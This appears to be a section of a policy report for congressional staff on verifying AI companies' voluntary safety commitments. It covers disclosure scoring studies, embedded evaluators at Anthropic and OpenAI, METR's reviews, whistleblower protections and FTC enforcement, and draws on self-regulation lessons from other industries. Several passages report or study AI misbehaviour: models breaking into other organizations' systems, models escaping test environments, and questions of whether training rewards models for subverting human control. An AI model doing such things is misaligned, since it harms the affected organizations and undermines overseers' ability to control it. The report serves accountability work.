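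## Checking whether the promise is kept

A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually doesn't have to tell Congress, so someone has to look for the breach. Outsiders can read what the company publishes, but the best evidence comes from its internal records and employees. A congressional aide needs to know whether a finding is based on published documents or inside evidence, because a company can publish an excellent policy and not follow it.

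### Scoring what companies publish

The White House commitments of July 2023 did not assign anyone to check them, so four academic researchers did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, using only what the companies had published by the end of that year. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and all four then settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

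The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The weakest area was the security of model weights, which a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero there, and the other five earned 8 of the 48 available points between them, an average of about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the company scores.)

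These numbers measure what companies disclose, which may understate or overstate what they do. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish proof, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Eleven companies published no adequate evidence of protecting their weights, but a legislator can't conclude from this that they left the weights unprotected. A company might guard its weights well and keep quiet about how, since the details could help a thief. High scores can also overstate what companies do. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, although half of the 16 made no models that produce them. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

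Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they did about each part. For the September 29 accord, the report would be due on March 29, 2027. A committee could ask the signatories for such a report now and send them a list of yes-or-no questions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge quality as well. Its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

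| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

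OpenAI could score 83% in one study and a C in the other because the first measured whether the company had published evidence of an action, while in the second, experts judged whether its safety work was good enough. The experts' judgment is closer to what Congress wants to know, but it is harder to check because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One of the second study's indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organized, so the grade partly reflects agreement with the institute's politics.

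The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The two companies' July grades therefore leave out their worst known failures, which makes the grades weaker evidence of good security.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would admit a team of embedded assessors to check that it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on September 12. The accord later that month also called for an outside auditor but did not require this much access.

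Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work. The company said it used evaluators because it could not publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help attackers or competitors. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto their findings. The company can still require redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

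OpenAI gave Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assignments with separate scopes, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16. OpenAI can ask any of them to delay publication. In September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is standard practice for security flaws, but a committee should ask how long it can last.

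| Assessor | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff in the company's offices, with its equipment and internal tools | METR publishes its risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require it for sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; claims from employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
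| METR at OpenAI | Test and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, and versions of the model from that run | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety documents | One report, on released models only | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
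| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor training | Some findings as work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

The rule about employees could matter a lot. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. But Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. A congressional committee could use that disclosure to decide what to ask OpenAI.

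Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's limits in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though a dangerous model may exist inside the company for months before release, but it will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A congressional committee could request or subpoena that report by name, and a company generally can't refuse a congressional subpoena just because a document is commercially sensitive.

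These arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

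Mowshowitz thought that the four groups were credible and their work was worth doing, but that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. His assessment is fair. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes serious questions, such as whether training rewards models for subverting human control and whether anyone would detect it. Congress can learn more from a narrow investigation with published limits than from a broad one whose terms are secret. But a legislator should not describe the program as employee-like access just because Altman used those words in September.

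### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's October 20 review shows how easily someone could misquote an outside evaluator. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that misalignment in its models (a failure to behave as intended) posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic based this argument on eight claims, including that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that it would probably have noticed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop some of the harm.

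In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That main reason will weaken if the next models are more capable.

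METR agreed that the risk was low, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If an Anthropic lobbyist told a senator only that METR had agreed the risk was low, that would be true, but the senator would learn almost nothing about whether Anthropic could demonstrate it.

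The review was also fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and worked under older terms that let the company veto publication, but Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

METR then had much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on testing, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure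 were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Greater access came with more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is plausible, especially in a study of how to develop AI faster, but outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary for that purpose. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

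METR could not have made one of its comparisons without the private version of the risk report. In public, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The small difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the tests Anthropic uses to decide whether its strictest commitments apply.

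In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside review can also change what a company tells the public. After an earlier review, METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the two had discussed.

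*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR could not do this job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges also thought it was too small, and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR's reviews in October and November were more critical than one would expect from a captive evaluator, but the objection about its authority remains. Amodei compared the idea to supervisors placed inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its government examiners, and their regulator can impose penalties.

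Even a perfectly independent evaluator would face another problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can apply established rules to a company's accounts, while an AI evaluator often has to use judgment. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can test it and develop standards. If a company has good reasons to keep some evidence secret, cleared government experts or committee staff could still read it.

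### What Congress can check itself

A follow-up letter takes the least effort of any check, and it works best when the company has published something new to compare with its earlier answers. On September 16 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. House members had been asking since August how often OpenAI's models had acted outside their limits. The six reports are useful examples, but they don't show how often this happened. In a good follow-up, members would ask how many cases met the framework's criteria, how many of those OpenAI had not published, and why.

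The Government Accountability Office can check the government's half of a bargain. A committee could ask it how many models developers submitted for early testing under Trump's June executive order, how many days the agencies had with each one, and what they did with the results. If a developer promised 30 days' access and an agency's records show 10, the office can find the shortfall without inspecting the developer's files. Its reviews often take a year or more, and intelligence agencies have historically resisted its audits, so the National Security Agency's role in the framework could make a review harder.

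#### Whistleblowers

Neither method would necessarily have revealed the two OpenAI employees' warnings about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. Employees can take such warnings directly to a member of Congress, and the House has a Whistleblower Ombuds office that trains congressional staff to handle them. An aide should agree with the employee on a safe way to communicate before accepting documents, and should not promise anonymity that the member's office may be unable to preserve.

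Existing federal whistleblower protections leave a large gap for AI because most of them cover people who report suspected violations of the law. A federal trade secrets law, for example, lets an employee disclose a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation, without being liable for the disclosure. But a company can run a dangerous test or ignore its own safety framework without breaking any federal law, and an employee who reports it may have little protection from being fired.

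Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties, to close this gap. It would protect employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. They could report it to Congress, a federal agency or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company could not use an employment contract to make employees give up those rights. The bill will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

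The bill's protection for reports to officials or managers would not automatically cover conversations with outside researchers. The case of the three researchers OpenAI fired involved that kind of contact. Congress could extend the protection to reports to approved evaluators, which would also make embedded assessors more useful, but companies would reasonably want rules on who qualifies and how evaluators handle secrets.

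California already protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. The protection covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be protected.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices even when no law required the company to make the promise. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

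The Federal Trade Commission has long used its power to police unfair and deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2004 it challenged Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, for changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. An AI company that openly changes a safety pledge for future models has a much better defense than Gateway did, because Gateway's customers had already handed over their data in reliance on the old terms.

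The commission can most easily challenge a false statement about a product. If a developer advertised that independent experts had tested a model before release, and none had, customers might well have relied on the claim. A broken promise to pause development is harder to challenge, because the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to people choosing a chatbot. A promise in a private letter to a senator is harder still, unless the company repeats it to customers. This is a good reason to ask companies to publish their commitments on their websites.

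The FTC is not known to have brought a case against a frontier developer for breaking a safety pledge. It has challenged AI companies over claims about what their products could do. In November 2024, it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. But in December 2025 the commission set aside an earlier order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation, so it may be reluctant to bring a novel case about safety promises.

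Members of Congress can ask the FTC to investigate but can't make it. Even a successful case would usually produce an order rather than a fine, because the commission generally cannot impose civil penalties for a first deceptive claim. A company that later violates the order can face heavy penalties. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of breaching a 2012 privacy order. A state may be able to act sooner. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework.

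### Common ways promises fail

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Companies can also avoid keeping a pledge without changing its text, which can be harder to spot.

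| Failure | Documented example | What an aide can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company rewrites the policy before it binds | Anthropic replaced its 2023 pause pledge in February 2026 | Advance notice of changes; the aide should also save a dated copy |
| The company delivers less than it announced | Altman promised employee-like access, but Transluce got six weeks with selected materials | The number of people, the systems they can use and the dates |
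| The promise is too vague to test | Companies promised in 2023 to advance privacy, and Wang and colleagues could not tell what would satisfy this | A stated action and a measure of success |
| Crossing a threshold triggers no decision | The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about release | The name of the person who must act, and what they must do |
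| The public cannot see the evidence | Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative | A confidential reading by committee staff |
| Employees have a reporting channel but reason to fear using it | Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but it has actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute | A written waiver of such agreements for safety reports |

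## What studies of other industries found

Economists have studied how oil companies, banks, drugmakers and chemical companies behaved when they feared a new law. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the threat, so most of these studies compare companies or products that a law was likely to affect with ones it was less likely to affect. Companies under threat often did change their behavior, but the changes are easiest to establish where outsiders could look up listed prices. Researchers found little sign that voluntary programs made a difference when companies only had to describe their own efforts.

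### Oil, credit cards and drugs

During the oil crisis of 1979, many voters blamed the oil companies for high prices. Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, used the amount of television coverage of the crisis to measure political pressure on the companies. They compared heating oil, which households bought, with residual fuel oil, which electric utilities bought and whose price few voters saw. Neither product was under price controls. When coverage was heavy, the major US companies held down their heating oil prices relative to less visible competitors, but coverage made no difference to residual fuel oil prices. Because the same companies sold both products, a general change in their costs can't easily explain the result.

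The study's main weakness is that television coverage may depend on prices. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) pointed out that if reporters cover the oil industry more when prices jump, it is hard to tell which caused which. A companion article to the study, *Regulation via Threats* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1990), found that large companies also held down diesel prices when coverage was extensive. They did so less when the government was busy with other issues, or when unrest in the Middle East gave them another explanation for raising prices. The new Congress's inquiries into the Trump administration could similarly distract it from AI companies and ease the pressure on them.

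The credit card industry faced a shorter and more intense threat. Members of Congress introduced eleven bills to cap card interest rates in 1986 and 1987, and all died in committee, most with only one sponsor. The industry did not take them seriously. Then, in November 1991, President George H. W. Bush said he would like rates to come down, and the Senate almost immediately voted 74 to 19 for a cap of 14%, when the largest card companies were charging 19.8%. Within about a week, lobbying by the banks and a retraction from the White House had made the cap unlikely to pass the House, and by late April 1992 the trade press reported that the threat was easing.

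In *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, Stango (2002) found that the average card rate fell by about 0.6 percentage points within a year and 2.5 points within four years. The largest companies' rates had hardly moved in the previous decade. Stango also compared the 20 largest card companies, which members of Congress had singled out, with smaller ones. In 1992 the large companies cut their rates by 0.5 to 1.3 points more than the smaller ones, depending on the statistical model, though in one of the four models the difference could have been due to chance.

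Share prices provide a second test. In the 11 trading days after Bush's remark, shares in the large card companies fell 10.6%, while the market fell 3.9%. Stango then measured how far share prices moved in the five trading days after one of these companies announced a rate cut. The table shows the results, adjusted for movements in the wider market.

| | Cuts announced during the threat | Cuts announced at other times |
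|---|---|---|
| Company that cut its rates | Up about 11% | Almost no change |
| Its competitors | Up 4% to 5% | Down slightly, but possibly by chance |

A company's shares don't normally rise when a competitor cuts its prices. The most likely explanation is that investors thought each cut made a law less likely for the whole industry. If so, companies that didn't cut their own prices still gained from the cuts, an example of the free-riding problem.

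The share price result depends on only three announcements, and it weakens if a fourth, made a day after the threat supposedly ended, is included. Rates were also being pushed down because AT&T and other large companies had entered the market and lenders had become better at judging which customers would repay. Stango accepts that these changes could explain a significant share of the fall in rates. The study therefore shows that investors took the threat seriously, but not how much of the 2.5-point fall the threat caused.

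The eleven bills in committee in the 1980s gave card companies very little indication of what Congress would do, and it took the 1991 floor vote to show that 74 senators would support a cap. The dozens of AI bills introduced by 2026 look more like the 1980s bills, and Mark Warner's request for unanimous consent in September didn't produce a count of supporters either. A recorded vote on a short amendment might put more pressure on AI companies than another bill, even if the amendment later failed in the House. It could also backfire, since a lopsided defeat would show the companies they had nothing to fear.

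In 1993, drugmakers faced reports that President Bill Clinton's health care task force was considering price controls. By one measure, their shares lost more than 40% of their value relative to the market over the year in which the task force and the White House prepared the health care plan. Ellison and Wolfram studied the list prices of 106 of the best-selling prescription drugs. Of the 162 list prices that changed in the six months to October 1993, 82 rose by almost exactly 4.2%. In other periods, price changes were more spread out, and earlier changes tended to cluster at round numbers such as 5%.

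The companies had publicly promised to keep price increases at or below inflation. Merck made that promise in 1990, but no other major company joined it until health reform became a serious prospect. By March 1993, nine companies had made the pledge, and at least a dozen more followed that year. But consumer prices had not risen by more than 4% a year since July 1991, so 4.2% was above the inflation measure that the industry's trade association had cited. The only relevant figure that matched 4.2% was the previous year's increase in drugmakers' own prices. People who accepted the pledge should have asked which inflation rate the companies meant.

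The discounted prices that buyers actually paid, which Ellison and Wolfram had only for antibiotics, showed much less coordination. Increases in these prices varied less than usual in the six months to October 1993, but they did not cluster around one number. The companies may have cared more about how their published prices looked than about charging less, or discounts may have made coordination difficult. A drug's published price resembles an AI company's published safety framework in that critics can read either without learning what happens in practice.

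The clustering of drug price increases at 4.2% is too striking to be an accident, but it is less certain why some companies took part and others didn't. Companies that sold more drugs to the elderly, and so had more to fear from changes to Medicare, were more likely to raise prices by 4.2%, though the evidence for this is fairly weak. The length of a company's remaining patents made no clear difference. Ellison and Wolfram's *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, an earlier version of the research, found that companies with longer patents slowed their price increases more than their competitors in 1992 and 1994, but that companies were hard to tell apart in 1993. The drugmaker Eli Lilly, whose prices are in the data, helped fund the research.

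Some companies may also have responded to the pressure by making political donations instead of restraining their prices. In 1993, the companies with the longest-lasting patents increased their donations the most, while those that sold more to the elderly were more likely to make the price pledge. When an AI company announces a new commitment, an aide should also check its lobbying and political spending, since the company may be trying to satisfy Congress and defeat the bill at the same time.

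### Toxic releases and Responsible Care

Safety practice is closer to pollution control than to pricing, because a company can claim to be trying hard while outsiders struggle to judge the result. Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory of self-regulation by comparing releases of toxic chemicals across US states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, reasoning that organized residents can more easily win a strict law. Releases fell more where membership had grown, which supports the theory. But people who join conservation groups may also complain to a local factory, refuse to work there or elect officials who enforce existing laws more strictly. The study can't fully separate fear of a new law from these other pressures.

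The chemical industry's own program had weaker results. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public's opinion of the whole industry worsened. In 1989, the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to reduce waste, for example, but each could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

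King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, and between 130 and 160 of those companies were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production, because a large pesticide factory will pollute more than a small soap factory even with more careful managers.

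Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members sped up their improvement, while members continued at about the same rate as before. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the trade association could truthfully have said that pollution fell after it created the program.

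The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. It disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, although that comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured only toxic emissions, including accidental releases, so the program may have improved other things, such as worker safety, without affecting the result. Responsible Care might also have put pressure on non-members by raising the standard the public expected of everyone, in which case comparing the two groups would understate its benefits.

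King and Lenox contrasted the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry runs to inspect its own plants. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, judged it highly successful. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. No federal agency has that role for frontier AI. An AI company that ignores an outside evaluator's warning risks bad publicity, but the evaluator can't turn to a regulator with the power to order the company to stop.

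Responsible Care later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's reply to the research, which said that a new management system and a mandatory security program with third-party verification had replaced the old codes. Years later, King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving the program. By then, King believed that effective programs discipline their members with outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and usually have third parties check compliance. So a voluntary program with no penalties can improve if someone measures it and publishes the result.

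In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied individual facilities that were already subject to the federal Clean Air Act and had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

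The finding about threats is a problem for Congress, because the companies that most need pressure may be the least likely to keep promises made under it. This is a good reason to check a promise more carefully if a company made it reluctantly, as some signatories of the September accord may have done. The finding does not prove that threats make companies less sincere, since facilities that volunteered without a threat may have been better run to begin with.

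### Video game ratings

In December 1993, Democratic senators Joe Lieberman of Connecticut and Herb Kohl of Wisconsin held a hearing on violent video games. They focused on *Mortal Kombat*, in which a winning fighter could tear out an opponent's heart, and *Night Trap*, in which attackers hunted young women. They told the industry to create a credible rating system or Congress would do it. Nintendo and Sega, the two largest console makers, used the hearing to attack each other. Nintendo had removed the blood from its version of *Mortal Kombat*, and Sega's bloodier version had sold better.

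In February 1994, Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission that would work with the video game industry on ratings and impose them if the companies' own efforts were inadequate. The companies therefore knew how to avoid federal ratings. They formed a trade association that spring, and its Entertainment Software Rating Board opened in September, nine months after the first hearing, so Lieberman did not need to pass the bill.

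The ratings alone did little to stop children from buying violent games. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how companies sold violent entertainment. In 2000 it reported that companies had aimed the marketing of 83 of the 118 violent games it examined at children under 17, although all 118 carried a rating of Mature. The commission also sent unaccompanied teenagers into shops to try to buy such games. The results improved greatly over the next decade:

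| Year of the test or report | Teenagers who managed to buy a Mature-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2011 | 13% |

The board had existed for six years when the first test found that 85% of the teenagers could buy the games. Legislators could not have justifiably claimed success until about a decade after September 1994. Most of the improvement came while the commission was repeating its tests and publishing the results, and while state legislators and members of Congress were proposing new laws. It is hard to say which of these mattered most.

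In 2005 players found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* that the publisher had not disclosed to the board. The board's raters had relied on footage and descriptions from the publisher and had not played the game. The board changed the rating to Adults Only, and major retailers stopped selling that version. The board then required publishers to disclose hidden content too. Evaluators of AI models can likewise miss what a company leaves out when it selects the materials they see.

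In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, which removed much of the legal threat. The ratings survived because console makers require one before they allow a game on their systems, and many large retailers won't stock an unrated game. A publisher that stopped getting its games rated would lose access to most of its customers, whatever Congress did.

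### Online advertising's privacy program

Companies that track people across websites to show them ads went through a similar process, with a worse outcome. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission began to examine this tracking, and the largest advertising networks formed the Network Advertising Initiative. They agreed to tell people about the tracking and let them opt out. In July 2000 the commission praised the program but still asked Congress for a law, partly because companies could avoid the rules by not joining.

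Congress did not pass one, and in October 2001 the commission's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for new privacy legislation. The program then shrank from about a dozen companies to as few as two, according to the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group that published a critical review of it in 2007. The opt-out also worked badly because it relied on a small file in the user's browser. People who deleted such files to protect their privacy also deleted their request not to be tracked.

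Critics say the companies lost interest when the threat of a law faded. The timing fits, but several advertising networks also failed or merged when internet companies collapsed after 2000, which is another possible explanation. Later events make the critics' account more convincing. In late 2007 the commission held a public meeting on the subject and proposed new principles. The Network Advertising Initiative revised its code in 2008 and gained members, and a wider group of trade associations published its own principles in 2009.

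In February 2012, at a White House event, the advertising industry promised to honor a "Do Not Track" signal that people could turn on in their browsers. Advertising companies, browser makers and privacy groups never agreed on what the signal should require. Microsoft turned the signal on by default in its browser, which advertisers said did not reflect a real choice by users. The main industry group left the talks in 2013, and most websites continued to ignore the signal.

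California eventually required businesses to honor a similar browser signal, which the voluntary programs had not done. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other violations. Breaking a legal requirement to honor a signal can cost a company much more than breaking a voluntary promise to do so.

### Whether the effects last

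The video game ratings lasted because retailers and console makers enforced them for their own reasons. Nobody outside the advertising program had a similar reason to enforce it, because advertisers wanted the data and most users could not tell whether a company was tracking them. For AI, large customers and insurers could be the outside enforcers. Customers could refuse to buy from a developer without an independent assessment, and Congress could make federal agencies do the same by attaching a condition to their spending.

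Prices also stayed down after the threats of the early 1990s. Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most affected drugmakers later raised their prices faster to catch up. Credit card rates remained low too, which could mean the threat had a lasting effect, but competition from new companies may have kept them down anyway. Investors still took the threat seriously after Clinton took office. A rumor that he was considering a cap on rates sent shares in three specialist card companies down by an average of 11% in one day. They recovered the next day, when the White House denied the rumor.

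A safety promise probably won't last as long as a price cut, because customers notice when a price goes back up but would not notice if an AI company moved half of its safety researchers to other work. The oil companies showed less restraint when the government was busy with other matters, even though anyone could see their prices. AI companies are unlikely to behave better when their practices are less visible.

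### What carries over to AI

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, two years before the program began. The law produced comparable figures for members and non-members from before and after the program started, though it did not require companies to pollute less. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of them, because nobody outside the companies has a complete count of how often models have escaped their test environments, so nobody can say whether the September accord has reduced it.

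This is a strong argument for compulsory incident reports, even for legislators who dislike other regulation. Every company would need to use the same definitions, and reporting would need to start soon, because a later study needs figures from before and after a promise. As with the chemical data, a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them and may appear less safe than a careless competitor. Congress could reduce this problem by also collecting figures on how much testing and monitoring each company does.

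Some parts of AI safety are easier to measure now. The Federal Trade Commission's method of sending teenagers into shops would also work for testing how chatbots treat minors. Without needing the companies' cooperation, testers could open accounts as 14-year-olds, ask each chatbot for romantic conversation or advice on self-harm, and publish how often it complied. The same approach can't reveal whether a company monitors the models it uses internally, which is where the incidents of July 2026 happened.

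The small number of frontier developers makes an agreement easier to reach than it was in the drug industry, where more than 20 companies made up three-quarters of sales. But it also makes the agreement's effect harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare members with well over a thousand non-members. The accord has six signatories and only a few similar companies outside it, so one unusual company could account for any difference between the two groups. Researchers will have to rely more on detailed case histories, with documents showing why each company acted.

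Agreements among a few large competitors also raise an antitrust problem. In 1993 the drug industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce the companies' promise to limit price increases, with independent audits and a policy for dealing with companies that broke it. The department refused, even though the aim was to hold prices down. AI companies that agreed to delay new models could face a harder case, because customers would get the products later. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements that a federal agency approves and supervises. This would make it harder for the companies to say they cannot coordinate, but the largest ones could use the exemption to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

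AI changes faster than the products in these other industries, and this is the hardest difference to allow for. The credit card threat lasted about five months, and credit cards did not change in that time. Game ratings took nine months to create and another decade to work well in shops, but a description of violence that was useful in 1994 was still useful in 2011. An AI company can release several models in nine months, so a promise to run a particular test may be obsolete before a committee has checked it. Anthropic found that even its own thresholds became hard to apply.

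Promises to follow procedures, such as admitting an evaluator or reporting an incident within 72 hours, stay relevant longer. But Responsible Care consisted almost entirely of procedures, and its members improved no faster than nonmembers. A procedure is most useful when it gives an outsider something to measure and the right to publish the result, as with the emissions law for chemical factories and the undercover shoppers for games.

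## Deciding whether Congress caused the change

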